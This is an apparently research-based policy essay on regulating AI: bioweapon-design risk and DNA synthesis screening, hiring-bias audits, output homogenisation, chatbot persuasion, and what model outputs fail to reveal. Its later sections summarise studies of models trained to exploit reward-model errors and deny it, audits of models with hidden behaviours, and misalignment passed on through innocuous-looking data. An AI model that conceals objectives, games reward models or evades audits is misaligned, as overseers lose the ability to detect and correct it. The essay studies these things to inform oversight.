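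In March 2025 the US National Academies assessed what the tools could do in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. They found that existing tools could design fairly simple structures, including toxins, and could help researchers predict some effects of changing a known pathogen. No tool could design a new virus from scratch, partly because the data needed to train one did not exist. They also stressed that a design is only a computer file, and that anyone who wanted to use it would still have to make the organism or toxin and get it to work.

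Since then, scientists have used genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences much as chatbots learn from text, to help create new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports concern that a similar approach could work for small viruses with pandemic potential. Bacteriophages do not infect people and some have very small genomes, so their creation doesn't establish that AI can design a human pathogen. But it makes the 2025 finding about viruses a poor basis for a law meant to last ten years.

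### The risk chain and the case for scepticism

Wang and colleagues want regulators to look beyond the AI and trace a "risk chain", the sequence of steps that leads from an intention to a harm. In their biological example, someone who intends harm needs an idea, then biological data such as a genome, then a living organism, and must then grow, test and spread it. This person may lack the knowledge, money or laboratory for any of these steps.

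Regulators would first identify the obstacles at each step, then work out which ones existing law depends on and whether AI weakens those. AI could merge several steps into one, speed up slow work or identify materials that current controls don't cover. Most existing biosecurity rules depend on physical obstacles, such as limits on who can obtain dangerous pathogens. Wang and colleagues think these obstacles probably remain in place even if AI spreads knowledge widely. But a policy of removing sensitive methods from published papers would be much less effective if a chatbot could supply those methods.

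Some people thought the 2022 experiment caused needless alarm. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already has enough chemical weapons without AI inventing more. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker who has chosen an agent has a 2% chance of making it and then a 10% chance of delivering it. Anyone can choose a known agent, so the overall chance of success is 0.2% with or without a generator. A control on supplies that halved the chance of making the agent would also halve the overall chance.

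Evidence from drug discovery also supports the sceptics. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, note that a molecule with an excellent score may be physically impossible or too hard to make. They also cite an evaluation of models that predict how molecules bind to proteins, which found that accuracy depended strongly on how closely a case resembled the training data. A weapons designer would face the same problems, and predictions would be least reliable for molecules unlike any already known.

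But the calculation assumes that AI helps only with choosing an agent. Lu and Lewis mention Anthropic's announcement in May 2025 that it could not rule out its latest model giving malicious users dangerous knowledge about biological weapons. If a chatbot could guide a novice through laboratory work, the 2% would rise. A new compound could also weaken controls that apply only to listed chemicals.

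Wang and colleagues distinguish between AI that lets non-experts do what only experts could do before and AI that lets someone create a pathogen worse than any known one. General chatbots mainly raise the first concern, and specialised design tools the second. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse of design tools to come first from skilled and well-funded groups, such as state weapons programmes. Controls on commercial supplies are less effective against a state with its own laboratories than against a novice who has to buy everything.

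### Controls on data, models and access

A regulator can intervene at several points between the training of a design tool and the physical use of what it proposes.

| Point of control | Example of a rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Restrict data on dangerous pathogens | Vaccine researchers need the same data |
| The model | Require a report or a safety test before release | Many small laboratories build these models |
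| Access to the model | Check who the users are and why they need it | Stops working once the weights are public |
| The design | Compare it with known dangerous agents | Misses new agents and can't establish purpose |
| The order for physical material | Screen both the order and the customer | Misses suppliers that the rule doesn't cover |

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate targets for prevention.

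Some developers already restrict their training data. The team behind Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, left out viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. This makes the model worse at working with such viruses, and nobody has to inspect its outputs to achieve that. But leaving out dangerous examples doesn't always prevent a model from producing them. The 2022 generator proposed nerve agents that were not in its training data. Evo 2's weights are also public, so other people can train the model further on their own data.

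The US government tried to regulate the models themselves with a compute threshold. In 2023, an executive order from President Biden required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations. This was a thousandth of the order's threshold for general models, but still far too high to cover many design tools. Moulange and colleagues calculated that RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein shapes, took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, about 1/270 of the threshold. They estimated that training the program, which has 130 million weights, cost about $10,000.

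Larger biological models did exceed the threshold. Evo 2's biggest version has 40 billion weights and its developers trained it on about 9 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. The threshold would therefore have covered a model whose developers had removed dangerous data, but not a small one whose developers had taken no precautions. It had little time to affect either kind of model, because it lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

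A regulator has to find the developers, whatever trigger a law uses. Only a few companies train the leading chatbots, but academic laboratories and start-ups in many countries build biological design tools. Moulange and colleagues warn that such groups have less money for security and compliance, so a rule that a large AI company could afford to follow might end a university project.

Under managed access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and decides who may use it. Ekins and his co-authors recommended this, according to King's College London, along with a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical reasons. Ekins later also suggested waiting lists like the one OpenAI initially used for GPT-3.

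Managed access does more than any other control on AI to address the problem of purpose. The provider can check who a user is, ask about the project, and close the account if it notices an instruction to favour toxicity. No regulator could learn as much from the finished design. The provider must still separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones, and Lu and Lewis observe that many beneficial tasks are hard to distinguish from malicious ones.

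Managed access also has a drawback for science. Biologists commonly publish their models so that others can check and improve them, but they then can't control who uses them. Moulange and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator whose safety filter users could disable by deleting one line of code. Sokhansanj and Rosen (2025), in *Regulating genome language models*, reach a similar conclusion about privacy. A company can limit what its online model reveals about the people whose genomes are in the training data, but that limit offers no protection after the company publishes the weights. Sokhansanj and Rosen want models to have to meet standards before release.

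*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes reviewing the risks and benefits of such models early in the work. It is hard to decide which tools deserve a review. Wang and colleagues generally oppose rules aimed at a particular technology, but would accept one if rules on uses were impractical, the harm was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A restriction on every program that predicts protein shapes would probably fail the last condition, because so many researchers use these programs for ordinary work. There is a stronger case for restricting a model built to predict what makes a virus spread more easily.

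### Screening orders for DNA

A biologist needs physical DNA to do much with a genetic design, and many laboratories order it from companies that make it. The company can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and can check that the customer is a real laboratory with a reason to want it. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, this screening uses both a list and a test of purpose. The same checks apply whether a person or an AI system designed the sequence.

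The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) called screening "an effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. The US government was addressing a risk from AI by regulating a physical product. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it.

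The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the new policy has verification and penalties that the earlier framework lacked. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test how well the screening works. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years.

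The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that these machines move some DNA synthesis away from the commercial suppliers on which existing controls rely. Under the new policy, a machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Here the regulator imposes a requirement on the equipment as well as on the order.

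The government is phasing in the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Even then it will bind only people and organisations that take federal research money. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a later administration could change the policy. As of late 2026, no US statute requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening more widely, but Congress had passed neither by mid-November.

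Scientists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get the money to carry out its new duties. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not obliged, to buy back the many already in use. Gronvall also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

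Screening will probably need regular revision. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) predicts that screening will keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but will gradually become less effective as protein design improves. This decline is another reason to check customers as well as sequences, because a customer's identity and stated purpose remain informative even when the sequence is unfamiliar.

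A biologist can also send a design to a supplier in another country, and *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that sequences travel more easily than physical materials. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, without waiting for a treaty. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, and *Closing the implementation gap* sets out a common EU framework for checking both sequences and customers.

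Screening is still far from complete. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030, more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants genetic material to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain. Border checks are a weak substitute for screening by suppliers. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) reports that US border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

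Physical supply is nevertheless easier to police than design, because a supplier handles every order and can refuse to ship it. But the new US policy covers only DNA and RNA, not small molecules like those in the 2022 experiment. Ekins and his co-authors warned that many companies make chemicals to order with few checks, if any, on whether a new compound is extremely toxic. A supplier can look up a scheduled compound, but no list covers new ones, so it would have to predict a new compound's toxicity from its structure, using models much like those in the experiment, and then ask the customer what the compound is for.

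## Which harms appear only across many outputs?

Checking DNA orders or chatbot answers one at a time would miss a harm that exists only in the pattern of many outputs. For example, each rejection by an employer's screening software may look reasonable, even though the software rejects one racial group far more often than another. Of these patterns, regulators have the most experience with discrimination. People also worry that AI makes writing more alike, and that chatbots could slightly shift many users' political opinions.

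### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom an employer selects. Suppose an AI tool shortlists 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 20 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the lower rate divided by the higher is 0.67.

When such a ratio is below 0.8, US agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. An employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is related to the job. Agencies have used this "four-fifths rule" since 1978. It appears in *Information on impact* (2010), part of the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination.

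The guidelines warn that a low ratio may mean little when the numbers are small. A standard test for chance is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together, here 25%. The result is about 1.6. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would still appear about 10% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, z is about 5.2, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million times. The ratio is 0.67 in both cases, so it can't show whether the tool or luck is responsible.

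The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of two percentage points gives a ratio of 0.96 if the rates are 50% and 48%, but 0.67 if they are 6% and 4%.

### Testing language models with paired applications

Researchers can test whether a tool reacts to race by changing only the applicant's name. Economists first did this with human employers. In an American experiment from 2004, applications with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with distinctively Black names, so the ratio of Black to White callbacks was again 0.67.

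In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated the experiment with 14 language models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of fictional candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It approved only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black name in 443.

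None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these gaps could easily be chance given how many models the researchers tested. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they trained newer models to behave better, then moved closer to neutral. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and one model is weak evidence about 2023 models in general.

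An applicant rejected by GPT-3.5-turbo could not have learned any of this from the rejection. Someone who resubmitted the same application under another name might have received a different answer. But nearly a third of the pairs with different answers favoured the Black name, so it would have taken many such pairs to establish which names the model favoured overall.

The results of even a large test may not hold in another setting. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. Each request asked the model to rate an applicant from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank four candidates. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did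 not find this reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

The order in which candidates were listed affected their ranking about as much as race did, or more. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. When the researchers showed the models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When later asked what the request was for, they usually described it as a test for bias. The equal rankings reveal little about how the models would rank real applicants with different qualifications. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore warn that clearing a model in one format does not clear it for the others.

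Both audits suggest that large racial gaps based on names alone are unlikely in the recent models they tested, but they can't show that a real hiring process is fair. A tool that marks applicants down for employment gaps, for instance, would treat a man and a woman with the same gap identically. It could still reject more women, because more women have taken time off to raise children. To detect this, an auditor needs records of what happened to real applicants.

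### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is aimed at the distribution of outputs. It applies to employers that use automated tools to assess applicants or candidates for promotion. According to the DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city department that enforces the law, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its "impact ratio". If the tool produces scores, the Rules of the City of New York require the auditor to find the median score and compare how many people in each group scored above it.

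The employer has to publish a summary but doesn't have to do anything about a bad result, though other discrimination laws still apply. The company that built the tool has no duties under this law.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for these summaries for more than a year and found 116 audits, 53% of which had at least one impact ratio below 0.8 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, but an employer without one isn't necessarily breaking the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tool.

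Missing data made many of the results unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 25 of 100 applicants from one group and 30% of applicants from the most successful group. The impact ratio is 0.83. If another 20 applicants did not state their race and all belonged to the first group, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.25. On this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the rest, the figure was 28%. The city forbids auditors to infer an applicant's missing race or sex.

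The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers, which can hide discrimination. If one employer shortlists 30 of 100 applicants from the first group and 20 of 100 from the second, and another does the reverse, the pooled rates are both 25%. The impact ratio is then 1, though each employer's own ratio is 0.67. Yet a small employer may need pooled data, since a gap among 200 applicants could be due to chance. An auditor could report both the pooled figures and each employer's own, so that pooling doesn't hide a gap.

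In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### The dispute over unequal results

The federal government is moving away from judging employers by selection rates. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The objection has some force, because in the example with 30 and 20 people shortlisted, the employer could reach a ratio of 0.8 by adding four people from the second group because of their race, without improving the tool. But a regulator that ignores selection rates would have trouble finding a faulty tool whose maker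 never intended to discriminate.

According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not change the employment discrimination statute or end private and state claims over unequal results. The government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules. The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

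In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop collecting employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers. Those reports cover employees but not rejected applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from them. Investigators can still use them to see whether a company employs unusually few people from some group. Without them, the agency would depend more on complaints from applicants, who rarely know how other applicants fared.

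### Writing that becomes more alike

In 2024 Doshi and Hauser published an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative and better written, and the least creative writers gained most. But the assisted stories were more similar to one another. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, but readers could have noticed the loss of variety only by comparing stories.

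*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, looked for the same problem in the models themselves. The researchers reported that a model tends to repeat itself and that different companies' models give similar answers. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They wrote that the answers formed two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

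They measured similarity by converting each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is close to 1 when two answers have much the same content. Jiang and colleagues treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions.

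Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison proves little, because two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary even if their ideas differ. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas about the same question, 20–32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected human answers to the same questions, which are needed to tell whether the models are less varied than people.

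The critics also put the question about time to 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, with many rarer images among the rest. In answers from the original study, the river was more common, at 90.2%. The models therefore used the river in most answers, but they had not settled on just two ideas. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects the critics tested. They found that rewording the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests that users can get some of the variety back without a developer retraining the model.

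Anyone with access to several chatbots can repeat these tests. Measuring whether published writing has become more uniform is harder, because a researcher needs comparable texts from before people used AI and has to rule out other causes, such as fashion. Providers know much more about how often people ask for stories and, if users write inside the service, how much of each answer they keep.

The case for a law against similar writing is weak. Similar writing has no identifiable victim, the writers benefit, and a rule requiring varied answers would push chatbots to give worse answers to questions with a single correct one. A government worried about culture could pay for unusual work or support competing developers without telling developers what their models should write.

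Similar decisions by many organizations are more serious. Suppose ten employers each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the applicant has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 1 in 2. Each employer's selection rates could be the same in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference. A regulator could detect the problem only by following applicants across employers, or by asking the vendor how many of its customers had rejected the same people.

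### Small shifts in political opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports the largest experiments on chatbots and political opinion. In three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with chatbots instructed to change their minds. They used 19 models and 707 issues, and measured how much people agreed with a political statement.

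Extra training aimed at persuasion made chatbots up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. When the researchers contacted some participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, more than a third of the original effect remained.

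These results show that a chatbot can change opinions when someone sets it up to do so and people agree to talk to it. They don't show what happens in an election, where people may ignore the chatbot, hear from the other side, or change their opinion but not their vote.

A much smaller effect could still matter if it always pointed the same way. If 10 million voters asked a chatbot about an election, and a slight slant in its answers moved one in 500 of them from one candidate to the other, 20,000 votes would switch. The gap between the candidates would change by 40,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. If half the switches went each way, they would cancel out. These figures are invented, and no experiment has measured an effect of this kind across a whole electorate.

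Nobody could see such an effect in a single conversation, and outsiders would struggle to measure it. A researcher would need about a million voters in each of two randomly assigned groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one vote in 500. A chatbot's slant is much easier to detect than its effect on votes. If it favoured one party in 52% of the answers in which it took a side, about 5,000 such answers would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the slant.

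An outside researcher could collect those answers by asking the chatbot questions through ordinary accounts. But a chatbot that remembers its users may lean different ways for different people, which new accounts would not reveal. Only the provider has the real conversations. A regulator could require it to report how its answers on political topics vary between groups of users, or to let approved researchers analyse the records with names removed. These records would be highly sensitive because they show what people think about politics, which is a good argument for starting with outside tests.

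### Auditing the decisions of the people who use AI

Employers might reply that a regulator should examine their decisions rather than the tool. Two employers could get very different results from the same scoring tool. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 54 of 100 in another score above 50, while 10 and 6 score above 80. An employer that interviews everyone above 50 has an impact ratio of 0.9, while one that interviews only those above 80 has a ratio of 0.6. New York's calculation for scoring tools uses the median, so it could give both employers the same ratio.

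The tool is also only one stage of hiring. A recruiter may override it, and some applicants get an interview through a friend. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier researchers who consider audits of isolated tools incomplete for this reason. The EEOC's guidelines likewise start with the results of the whole selection process, called the "bottom line". If those results show no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't ask the employer to examine each stage.

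This reply is largely right about discrimination. The employer chooses the cut-off, holds the records and makes the decision that affects the applicant. But an employer with 200 applicants may be unable to tell bias from chance, whereas a vendor with 50 such customers could examine 10,000 applications and correct the tool for every customer. A rule that applied only to employers would leave the vendor with little duty to check for bias. US courts may still give vendors a reason to check. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

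The reply works less well for political influence. A regulator can hold a campaign responsible for instructing a chatbot to win votes. But if a general chatbot leans slightly towards one party by default, its millions of users have only asked ordinary questions, so there is no user decision worth auditing.

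## What can a system contain that its outputs do not show?

An outside tester can detect a chatbot's political slant by asking it enough questions. But a tester with millions of a system's answers can still miss other properties, either because they appear only in unusual conditions or because the system behaves differently during tests. A user can also combine several harmless answers into something dangerous, and the provider can notice this only by looking at that user's requests together.

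A regulator may need the model's weights, its training data or the company's records to find properties that a system's outputs do not show. People disagree about how much anyone can learn from these materials.

### Hidden objectives

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could discover an aim that a model conceals. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second program that scores answers roughly as people would. Reward models make mistakes, which a chatbot can learn to exploit.

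Researchers wrote documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make when scoring responses, most of them invented, and trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on these documents. One supposed mistake was giving recipes a higher score if they contained chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the 52. It began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it not to admit this aim when asked. A user who received a recipe with unnecessary chocolate would have had little reason to suspect that the model had such an aim.

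Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the objective. Their methods included searching the data, provoking odd behaviour and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not discover the objective.

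The result suggests that auditors who see only outputs can miss an objective that auditors with the weights and the data find within days. But only one team was limited to outputs, and its failure could be partly due to lack of skill or bad luck. The successful teams all had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the contest which mattered more.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a larger scale. The researchers produced 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated one model at a time and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as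 a success if any guess was right.

With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied texts, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format, where it was no longer answering as an assistant. Tools for reading or changing the model's internal activity did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these tools, which altered the internal activity to make the model more honest, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%.

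These results weaken the case for demanding access to weights, but they don't show that checking outputs is enough. The agent's best tool required more control over the model than a company's chat app usually gives its users. An auditor with only a collection of past answers could not have used that tool, or even asked the model a follow-up question. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not give their agent the training data, which the successful teams had in the earlier contest.

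Even a fairly good audit leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects such behaviours 58% of the time with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. In both studies the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the detection rate for an aim that arose by accident could be higher or lower.

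### Traits passed on through harmless-looking data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher, a practice called distillation. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that the student can pick up traits of the teacher that a reader would not find in the text.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers in the expected format. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it for its favourite animal. It answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. When the researchers asked language models to search the numbers for the trait, the models could not reliably find it.

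Another experiment used a teacher that gave harmful advice because the researchers had trained it to write insecure computer code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its answers. Students trained on the rest gave harmful or otherwise misaligned replies to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with below 1% for students of a normal teacher.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its number answers depend on a + 2b, and its preference for owls increases with b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises b to 0.1, which also raises its number answers by 0.2. The student starts from the same weights and is trained to copy only the number answers. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to that weight's effect on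 the answers, so one step might raise a by 0.02 and b by 0.04. The increase in b slightly strengthens the student's preference for owls, although it was trained only on numbers.

The same holds for a model with billions of weights, as long as the changes are small. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the answers the student copies. If the student minimises squared error, one training step of size η changes its weights by about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

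Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer applies. If the number answers of the two-weight student depended on a − 2b, for example, copying the teacher would make it like owls less.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Later work has relaxed this condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo repeated the number experiment with small open models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They counted how often a student was more likely to choose its teacher's favourite animal than any student of an unbiased teacher was.

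| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Share of students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is usually far weaker without one.

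Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found it only with LoRA. Tang and colleagues have since produced it when training all of a small model's weights.

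An inspector checking the training data for objectionable content would find none in the owl teacher's numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) also reports that standard checks would miss the signal. It describes a statistical trace of the teacher's bias in the way the data would change a student's weights, which might lead to a better check. The data may also contain simpler clues. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that used each number as often as the teacher had, the Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference. Students from another model family acquired only 5–36%.

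A regulator would learn more from a record of which model generated the data than from reading the numbers. If the teacher later turns out to have a dangerous trait, the regulator would know which students to test for it. A tester can find the trait by asking the student the right question, but one who has never heard of the owls is unlikely to ask about them.

### Whether a model contains a copy of a work

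Training can also leave whole texts in the weights. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London decided a week apart whether an AI model itself contained copies of the works its developer had trained it on.

The Munich case concerned nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, showed that ChatGPT would produce the songs' lyrics in response to very simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of a named song. OpenAI accepted that it had trained on the lyrics but argued that GEMA had to identify specific data in the model. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court rejected that argument. The judges concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, because they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

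The court held that the lyrics were physically fixed in the model, which made the memorisation a reproduction under German copyright law. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* quotes the court's finding that both the memorisation and the chatbot's answers infringed copyright. On this reasoning, a filter that stopped ChatGPT from outputting the lyrics would prevent only the infringement in its answers, and the copy in the weights would still have to be licensed or removed.

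The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) explains that the judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but ruled that a model that does not store or reproduce any copyright works, and never has, is not one.

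Comparing Stable Diffusion's size with the size of its training data makes the judge's view of the model easier to understand. Its first public version had roughly a billion weights, and its developers trained it on about two billion images. At two bytes per weight, the model had about one byte of storage per image, far too little to hold them all. A model of that size could still store a few images that appeared many times in the training data.

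The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court had proof that a model could reproduce particular works, while the London judge ruled on a model that she found stored none. The laws differed too, since the German claim was about making a copy and the British one was about importing one.

In the Munich case, the outputs were enough to prove what the model contained. A work's absence from the outputs is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't contain it, because a filter may block the work or nobody may have tried the right request. A rights holder who gets no lyrics from a chatbot would learn more from the training data, which would at least show whether the developer had used the songs.

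Neither ruling is final. The Munich decision was under appeal at the city's Higher Regional Court as of May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The Munich judges had mentioned a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, that could settle some of the same questions. Getty received permission to appeal on December 16, 2025, and its appeal was still pending in May. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty argues something can be an infringing copy without involving an actual copy, and that the judge thought the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. If Getty wins, a model could infringe UK copyright even if nobody can get a protected work out of it.

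### Different behaviour during tests

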